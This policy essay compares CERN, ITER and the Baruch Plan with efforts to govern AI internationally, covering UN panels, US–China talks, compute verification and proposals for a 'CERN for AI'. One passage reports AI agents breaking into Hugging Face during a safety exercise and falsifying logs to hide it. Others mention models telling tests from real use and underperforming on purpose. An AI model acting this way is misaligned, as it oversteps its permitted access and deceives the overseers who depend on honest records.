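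Physicists at CERN discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, and CERN made it free for anyone to use in 1993. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, although contributions follow national income and Germany pays about a fifth of the total. Large states can accept equal votes on decisions such as which accelerator to build next. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, but it ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine, even though its physics has almost no military value.

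ITER, an international fusion project, began in 1985, when the leaders of two rival powers, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan, endorsed joint fusion research at their first summit. The seven members signed the present agreement in 2006 and expected the reactor to start in 2016. Under the schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the main experiments, with deuterium and tritium fuel, in 2039. The same plan added about €5 billion to the cost. The total is uncertain because members mostly contribute finished components instead of money, and each pays its own manufacturers. The US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion in 2018, but ITER disputed that figure.

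Some of the delay comes from the way the members share the work. Each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided up the components even where a single supplier would have been simpler. European and South Korean companies, for example, make the nine steel sectors of the reactor's vessel. In 2022 ITER reported that the edges of some sectors were too uneven to weld together as planned, and that cooling pipes elsewhere had corroded. Single countries also finish large machines late, so it's hard to say how much of the delay the seven-way split caused. ITER has at least kept its members together, including Russia, and American and Chinese parts go into the same machine.

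The Baruch Plan would have required much more. It drew on a report that Robert Oppenheimer and others had written for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspectors would struggle to police atomic plants under national control, since the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. If a state seized one of these plants, everyone else would have a clear warning. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN on 14 June, added a provision that no great power could veto the punishment of violators.

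The order of the steps was one of the main obstacles. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was in control, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while America alone had the bomb. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the details of control afterwards. That would have disarmed the United States before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. Gromyko also wanted to keep the veto. In July, while the talks continued, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its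 first bomb in August 1949.

In their study of this history, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that a technology dangerous enough to threaten everybody can win broad support for radical schemes of control, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. They also found that officials had less of a grand strategy than one might expect and mostly muddled through.

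### What success seems to need

Collaboration seems to go best when members want something that none of them can easily afford alone, and when sharing the results takes away little of their value. It also helps if no member has to give up a lead and if the joint body needs no power over anything its members consider vital to their security. CERN fits this description almost perfectly. ITER fits fairly well, and its troubles have been in engineering and management. The Baruch Plan did not meet the last two conditions, because it would have required the United States to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union to let an international authority run its uranium mines.

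Three cases are weak evidence for any of this. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. When research has no military value, usually nobody has a strategic lead in it, so we can't tell which condition mattered. People may also remember these cases partly because they fit the lesson neatly.

The Human Genome Project was an international collaboration that succeeded in a field with obvious commercial value. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, still sells fuel to power stations, although its centrifuges could also make material for bombs. But the three countries were allies, and they did not keep all their secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer with a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to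 Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco's history shows that states can share a dangerous technology and run it well, but that one employee can undo much of the benefit.

General AI looks more like atomic energy in 1946 than particle physics in 1954. It has great military and commercial value, and one country's companies are ahead. Proposals that require that country to give up its lead are therefore unlikely to succeed. Cooperation on narrower matters may be much easier, and most of the agreements governments have reached on AI so far are narrow.

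### Shared evidence about AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the broadest of the new bodies. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's job is to assess existing research and write an annual summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend specific policies. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't advise on the uses that worry rival governments most.

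The preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including AI science and its likely direction, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel says that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa doubted that the forces driving AI forward would deliver its benefits.

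The panel has since published its first report on a single subject, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, the panel wants governments to introduce protections now, without waiting for scientists to explain exactly how accidents happen. This advice is sensible given the dilemma, but it is close to a policy recommendation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such panels depend on a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that fit political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. The panel could lose authority if it says too little or too much.

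Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and should meet next in New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, including the many without a frontier developer. The Dialogue lets them compare policies and put their concerns on record, but it can't set binding rules for governments or developers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from an older and more technical effort, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio led the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. They found that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.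 They make no policy recommendations. *Time* reported that the American government, which had backed the first edition, did not back this one.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out what scientists should study next. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of over 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions. The participants sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. They also argued that competing companies and countries have a common interest in some of this research. The list can help funders choose between projects, but the meeting had no money to distribute and no authority over laboratories.

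The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does more practical work. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later, after Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint tests of AI models, partly to find out how much the results depend on how each institute sets up the test. In 2025 they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Common methods would help countries trust each other's results. But the Network cannot approve or block a model, and China isn't a member.

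Some of the same people run these bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the safety report and was among the leading contributors to the Singapore Consensus. He may well be right, but the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The UN wants to go further. At a special AI safety summit it held with Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He also wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, and to share lessons from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Many governments cannot assess an AI system, so the UN supports 27 centres of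 excellence in five regions to help them learn, and Guterres has proposed a fund for this. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that inequality would grow if only a few wealthy regions could develop and govern AI (TechCentral.ie, *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*). The fund and centres could make smaller states better informed, but they wouldn't give those states any power over a developer in California or Beijing.

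### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The governments of those developers have started to talk directly. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said then that the two countries would work out how to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) adds that Bessent thought it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead, and believed Beijing wanted to talk because of it. So from the beginning the Americans wanted agreements that would preserve their lead.

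The two leaders met again at the White House in September. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

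The channel might be used for incidents like one in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If agents like these had broken into a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A prompt warning could prevent that mistake, and Washington would lose little by sending one, but the government has to know about the incident first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the news on. He also expects the channel to need its own technical staff.

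Bessent gave the fullest account of American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings, but he wanted both countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he had not mentioned whether the incident channel was working yet. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

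Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The reported agreement goes further than the one from November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

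In its more cautious published account, China called for preventing AI's security risks and keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington also has not explained what counts as involving a person, and the public has no text to consult. One officer might approve a whole operation and let software choose the targets, or a commander might have to confirm every strike.

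On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. That wording dates from the Reagan years and commits nobody to anything new. There was no similar written statement on military AI. One would have been harder to draft, but its absence suggests that the American and Chinese governments had not agreed on much detail.

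China and the US also disagree about where rules should come from. Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to discuss worldwide rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules (The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*), but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

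The competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the new rule also restricts Chinese companies from renting AI chips remotely, which had let them get around the ban on buying them. Bessent saw no contradiction between these measures and the military understanding, and he may be right. In the Cold War, the hotline between Washington and Moscow survived much hostility because neither side had to give up a weapon to use it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any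 talks on cooperation.

Trump and Xi should soon have another chance to reach a written agreement. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### How much American and Chinese researchers work together

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated much more than their governments have. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that they wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries. The annual number of these papers roughly quadrupled over the period and was about two and a half times that of Britain and China, the next pair. But it grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021.

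*Wired* examined the papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found that 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a change small enough to be chance. Joint work has therefore continued through years of chip controls, but it makes up a small part of the field. Researchers also build on each other's work without collaborating directly. *Wired* found Meta's Llama models in 106 of the papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen in 63 with authors at American ones.

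AlShebli, Memon, Evans and Rahwan (2024) analysed five million AI papers for *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. They matched papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries with similar papers from one country and found that the joint papers had more impact. Collaboration may improve the research, or strong researchers may find it easier to attract partners abroad. Matching can't fully separate these explanations. The study also found that most AI scientists who move to China come from the United States, that most who move to the United States come from China, and that they keep working with people in the country they left. Policies that discourage migration could therefore reduce joint research.

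Governments have made scientific collaboration between America and China harder. From 2018 to 2022 the American Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it prosecuted several academics, some of whom were acquitted or had their charges dropped. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. In December 2024 the American and Chinese governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

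Co-authorship is also a poor guide to cooperation at the frontier. Most joint papers come from universities, while the frontier developers publish less than they used to. A student in Beijing and a professor in California can write ten papers together without learning how OpenAI trained its latest model. This limits how far ordinary science can bring the rivals together, but it also means that joint papers probably reveal fewer secrets than their critics fear.

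### The nuclear tests of 1988

Rivals can sometimes share research even on weapons, if they choose the subject carefully. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Washington had still not ratified it in the 1980s, partly because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit. They estimated the size of a test from its seismic waves, with a formula of roughly this kind:

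*m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the rock. The Americans knew *a* well for their Nevada site, but the rock at the Soviet site, Semipalatinsk, absorbs less of the wave, so a Soviet explosion of the same yield produced a higher magnitude. If *a* is about 0.35 higher at Semipalatinsk, an analyst who uses the Nevada value will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then appear to be an illegal one of more than 400.

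In 1988 the two countries settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. They put a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield. Seismometers recorded the same explosions, so both sides could compare the methods. The visitors learned how big each explosion was but not how the bomb worked. Two years later the governments signed new verification rules, which let the host block signals that might reveal a weapon's design, and the treaty came into force that December.

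The joint experiment gave both countries a way to check a promise they had already made, without helping either build a better bomb. It also helped that Gorbachev and Reagan wanted agreements by then. In 1983, a joint experiment would probably have been impossible however good the science was.

### AI research that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thinking to AI. A joint project could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It could also expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification and on common safety procedures carries the least risk. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of models need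 more care.

Verification is the closest parallel to the 1988 tests. A rule might cap the compute used to train a model, and each side would want to check the other's compliance without revealing its own methods. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, while the developer keeps a record of the data and code it used. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to check whether each snapshot leads to the next.

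Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole training run. If a developer has falsified 5% of the stretches of a run and inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Secrecy is the harder problem, because whoever repeats part of a run needs the data and the weights. A neutral computer could do the work and report only whether the records match, but nobody has yet built one that two rival governments would trust. Inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips, because the check would miss training on chips they don't know about.

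In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI, although some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been rigorously tested. That unfinished work is a good reason to share the research early. If only American engineers design a monitoring device, Chinese officials will suspect that it spies on them, and American officials will suspect the same of a Chinese device, so both sides should be free to take the device apart.

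Common procedures are also fairly safe to share. The incident channel will need a definition of a serious incident, a form for reporting one and a rule about who may restart a halted system, and a rival could learn very little from these about how to build a better model.

Joint evaluation is riskier. A test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon has to contain some knowledge of biological weapons. A rival can also learn from the results where a model is weak. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is probably safe if it is limited to general matters, such as how long to test a model or how to detect one that underperforms on purpose. It would be unwise to exchange the dangerous test questions themselves, or a list of the tricks that get past a particular model's safeguards.

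Research on making AI obey is the hardest to classify. A method that keeps an AI agent within its instructions would also make a rival's military AI more dependable. Yet Americans have good reason to want China to be able to control its AI, because otherwise nobody might. The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s with permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too.

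*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) compares cases in which states did or did not help rivals with nuclear safety. Governments can share a simple idea in a conversation, but sharing a complicated technology usually requires their scientists to work together for a long time, because much of what they know isn't written down. Security officials fear this long contact most. AI safety methods may also be complicated. If so, publishing papers will not be enough, and governments will have to decide which of their scientists may spend months with the other side's.

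Each country could start by training a small model for the purpose, on chips and data it doesn't mind showing to foreign visitors. The visitors would then try to work out how much compute the hosts had used, while the hosts tried to deceive them.

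## Could an international laboratory build general AI?

If rival governments learned to check each other's training runs, some of them might go further and train a model together. People who want this often call for a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that several states would own and that would do AI research itself. Chatham House notes that CERN's design has already inspired joint bodies in molecular biology and astronomy. But people use "CERN for AI" to mean quite different institutions, only some of which would try to build general AI.

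### What a "CERN for AI" might do

The smallest version of an international laboratory would only study risks. Frazier, in a paper for the legal website Lawfare, argues that an international body should do the research on AI's dangers that regulators need before they can write good rules. He draws lessons from CERN, but such a body could test other people's models without training a large one itself.

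Koukoulopoulos, who proposed a "CERN for AI-assisted science" in September 2026, mainly wants better tools for researchers. Governments would pay for frontier AI systems that academics could use free up to a limit. Researchers with larger projects would apply for more computing power, as astronomers apply for time on a telescope. Scientists could also work on confidential data and half-finished ideas without worrying that a company might train its next model on them. He thinks the European Union and Canada could start together, since Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing and the president of the European Commission had just proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member.

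An international laboratory could run open-weight models that others have trained. These models would lag behind the best commercial ones, but the laboratory would cost far less than one that trained its own, and it would not have to build general AI.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what a CERN for AI should be or do. It sorts the proposals into five concepts and suggests using Michael Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy, to find out which concept would deliver the most value and what coordination problems it would face. The five forces are competition among the existing companies in an industry, the threat of new ones entering, the availability of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers, and the bargaining power of buyers. An organisation usually finds it easier to create and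 keep value where these forces are weak.

By these standards, a laboratory that sold access to frontier models would be in a poor position. It would compete with some of the richest companies in the world, its customers could switch to a free open-weight model, and it would depend on Nvidia to design its chips and on TSMC to make them. A laboratory for safety research would have fewer competitors, because the results are hard to sell. Its difficulty would be with suppliers, because only the developers of frontier models could grant the access it needs.

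### Four designs

Four proposals describe a laboratory that would build advanced AI itself. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single world laboratory with a monopoly. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, design a European laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a collaboration that companies and countries would join gradually. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) combines a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies with three other institutions.

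| | MAGIC | European laboratory | Brundage's collaboration | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state, perhaps with the US and China in the lead | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | The US and its allies, then China, eventually everyone | The US and democratic allies |
| Mandate | Sole developer of advanced AI | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and uses for it | Make AI secure and safe, then take it far beyond human level | Frontier models, in time absorbing other projects |
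| Cost | No estimate | €30–35 billion over three years | No estimate | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| Security | Isolated computers, closely monitored staff | Two tiers, with sensitive work at a central site | Protection against the most capable states | American security agencies guard it |
| Who decides | No voting rule | A board of governments, with votes partly weighted by money | Many parties, in ways still to be settled | The US government, after consulting allies |

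MAGIC's members would forbid everyone else to train large models. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest limiting a training run to 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Cloud companies would block anything larger, and members would stop selling AI chips to states that refused to join. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. If the computing needed for a given result fell to a third each year, the limit would have to fall about eighty-fold in four years. An H100 chip costs roughly $2 an hour to rent and might run at 40% of its peak speed. On those assumptions, a run at the limit would cost about $1.4 million at first and less than $20,000 four years later, when inspectors could hardly monitor everyone able to afford one.

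MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and improve them only after proving them safe. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for better ideas. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, and its computers would be cut off from the internet. Staff who revealed secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one closed laboratory might have fewer good ideas than many separate ones. Its safety research could also be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model would make the largest models stronger.

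They set aside whether governments would agree to any of this. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, claims that MAGIC would let the world oversee dangerous AI democratically. The missing voting rule is a serious gap because nobody can assess that claim without knowing who would vote.

The European laboratory would not restrict other developers. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow much of its structure from ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Each research programme would run for at most five to seven years under a director with wide freedom. In a three-month trial period, the director would defend the plan to outside experts. A success rate of one in ten would be enough. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic questions, such as what happens inside a neural network. Partners across Europe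 would do most of the less sensitive work, so that many countries got a share. ITER's members divided up the work of building their reactor for a similar reason, but separate research programmes don't have to fit together as the sectors of the reactor's steel vessel do.

A board of government representatives would appoint the laboratory's head and approve the release of powerful models, but stay out of daily management. Companies could only advise. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish the weights of early models, license riskier ones to trusted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them but not copy them.

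Brundage puts security first because he expects that if companies pool their secrets before they can protect them, the secrets will be stolen. Members would start by designing chips and data centres that even a determined state could not steal secrets from. Next they would test each other's models for flaws and agree, with the public, on how much risk to accept, such as a one in a million chance of catastrophe for a step up in capability. They would combine their chips and trade secrets only after this, to build AI far beyond human ability, and would then distribute it around the world, in weaker versions where necessary.

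He wants to keep the technology in one institution but spread the power over it. The biggest decisions would need wide approval, and people chosen at random might make some of them. He admits he hasn't worked everything out, including military uses and who would make money from the results.

Belfield models his AI partnership on the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allies. The allies paid part of the cost and received contracts and aircraft, but the United States stayed in charge. The AI partnership would work in much the same way and would be based in the United States. Belfield expects that by 2030 a training run might use 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as GPT-4's, on a data centre that draws as much power as a city of a million people. Allies could share the cost. They also have things the United States needs, such as chip-making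 machines from the Dutch company ASML and TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and averaging the ranks would be misleading because a project that never starts is useless whatever its other qualities. The legitimacy ranking has also looked doubtful since June 2026, when the US government cut off Fable 5. Belfield expected allies to have influence because they could object or withdraw, but they had no time to do either.

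### Would the companies join?

A laboratory that merged existing projects would need the companies' consent, or a government willing to force them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known supporter of an international laboratory among the companies' leaders. In early 2025 he called for a CERN for AGI, where researchers from many countries would try to make the last stages of development as safe as possible. He also wanted an agency to watch for unsafe projects and a kind of technical United Nations to decide how people should use the results.

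He has since sounded less hopeful. At Davos in January 2026, he said he had always imagined that scientists would collaborate like this once general AI came close. But he thought the collaboration would be of little use unless the whole world accepted some minimum standards, and he said international cooperation was tricky at the moment. Google has not yet had to give anything up to support the idea.

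Brundage suggests two ways to get reluctant companies to start. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3%, and so on. Companies could also sign pledges that bind only once enough others have signed, so that nobody risks going first. But the contributions would have to become very large. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If each gave a fifth, the laboratory would have 1.2 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI would keep. If each gave half, it would have about 3 million, more than three times what OpenAI would keep. So the companies could give a joint laboratory a clear lead without buying new chips, but they would be handing over much of their business. Brundage points out that they would probably also need an exemption from competition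 law.

### The cost of competing

Without the companies' chips, a joint laboratory would have to buy its own. CERN spends about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That is about 450 times CERN's annual spending, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

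A laboratory with CERN's budget therefore could not keep up with the leading AI companies. CERN has never had this problem, because no company wants to build a bigger collider.

But $725 billion is much more than a frontier laboratory needs. Most of it pays for data centres that also serve cloud customers, search and advertising. According to Belfield, even an AI data centre typically costs about ten times as much as one training run on it. The comparison with $725 billion also doesn't show what governments could afford if they thought the matter urgent. The countries Belfield lists as possible partners together produce about $50 trillion a year, 1% of which is $500 billion.

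The European laboratory falls between these extremes. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the International Center for Future Generations, estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The centre notes that this equals a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. About €25 billion would go on data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million buys and connects some 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, each of which holds two processors about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If buildings and power took a third of the €25 billion, the rest would buy roughly a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Meta's Superintelligence Labs was using at the end of 2025. Europe could therefore have a serious AI laboratory for this money, but it would take about three years to get where several American companies already were.

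Safety research is much cheaper. If a laboratory had CERN's annual budget of $1.6 billion and spent $500 million on 1,000 researchers, the remaining $1.1 billion would rent about 63,000 H100s all year. That is enough for about 40 training runs of GPT-4's size, although the researchers would probably use most of the computing power to test existing models and study how they work inside. Many groups of governments could pay for this. Getting the newest models to study might be harder, because a company can refuse to share its weights at any price.

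A joint laboratory could probably build general AI if the leading developers contributed their chips and staff. A laboratory that started from nothing on a European budget would probably build it later than the companies, if at all.

### One more competitor

Even a laboratory that nearly caught up with the leading developer might do harm, by narrowing the leader's margin. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap between the top two teams lets the leader take more care. For example, if three developers know that their capabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the gap between the top two is 0.1.

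| What happens | Gap between the top two | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No joint laboratory | 0.1 | 90% |
| A new laboratory enters at 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A new laboratory enters at 0.75 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The top two merge and stay at 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this model, a joint laboratory helps if it absorbs the leaders, changes nothing if it is far behind, and makes the race more dangerous if it comes close to winning. MAGIC would solve this problem by making every other project illegal. Brundage hopes the collaboration would get so far ahead that a small project could not catch up even by ignoring safety. Belfield would have the best chips sold to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, to give other developers a reason to join. But a merger of Western developers might look to Beijing like an attempt at domination, which would increase enmity as well as widening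 the gap. Belfield suggests reassuring rivals by showing them edited versions of the laboratory's safety tests. He thinks including China is neither feasible nor desirable, while Brundage hopes China would join once the security worked.

The European design has the least protection against this objection. Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to one day be able to advance the most powerful AI in the world, and nothing in the plan would make anyone else slow down. They hope other developers would copy the laboratory's safety rules, in a "race to the top". But a developer that fears losing everything to a rival has little reason to copy rules that slow it down.

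### Keeping secrets

Member states would want their own people inside the laboratory, and any of them might take secrets home. Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the atomic spies, was a British citizen who came to Los Alamos with a team of allied scientists. If each employee had a one in a thousand chance of leaking something important in a given year, a laboratory with 200 staff would have an 18% chance of at least one leak that year, and one with 2,000 staff would have an 86% chance.

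All four designs therefore limit what people can see. Brundage would keep different technical discoveries in different teams, so that no single defector could reveal them all. He admits this could go too far, because outsiders can't trust a laboratory whose own staff don't know what it is doing. Strict security also drives people away. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in cramped rooms without windows, leave their phones outside and need permission to attend a conference abroad. LeCun's complaint that good scientists avoid secretive employers would apply to a public laboratory as much as a private one.

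Companies also leak information. Researchers constantly move between them, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company could reliably keep out even organised criminals. With help from intelligence agencies, a joint laboratory could plausibly protect its model weights better than companies do. It would probably protect its ideas less well, because visiting scientists can take ideas home without copying any files.

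### Slow votes and powerful hosts

By Seifert's count, CERN took almost four and a half years to set up, from the speech that proposed it in December 1949 until all twelve founders had ratified its convention. AI can change a lot in that time, since ChatGPT did not exist four and a half years before November 2026. Petropoulos and colleagues propose avoiding a new treaty by using a Joint Undertaking, an existing kind of EU body that can take private money and pay competitive salaries. This would not remove every delay. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is also a Joint Undertaking, and it chose restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require.

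The laboratory might also be slow once it existed. Brundage worries that a member with a secret project of its own could vote for delays while it caught up. A single decision-maker like Belfield's would be quicker, but the other members would then have little control. Members could instead require a large majority to start a dangerous training run and only a few votes to stop one. Disagreement would then delay the decisions that most need caution, but it would still be a problem in an emergency, such as a cyberattack on the laboratory.

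The country where the laboratory stood could also seize it. Governments have little reason to seize CERN, but one that feared losing a war might badly want a superintelligence. Under Belfield's plan, the United States would host, guard and direct the laboratory, so it would already have control. The neutral host in MAGIC's plan would be less threatening, but a country such as Singapore could not defend the laboratory against a great power. Any host would also need a steady supply of chips, which last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The United States could therefore weaken a laboratory in Geneva by refusing export licences.

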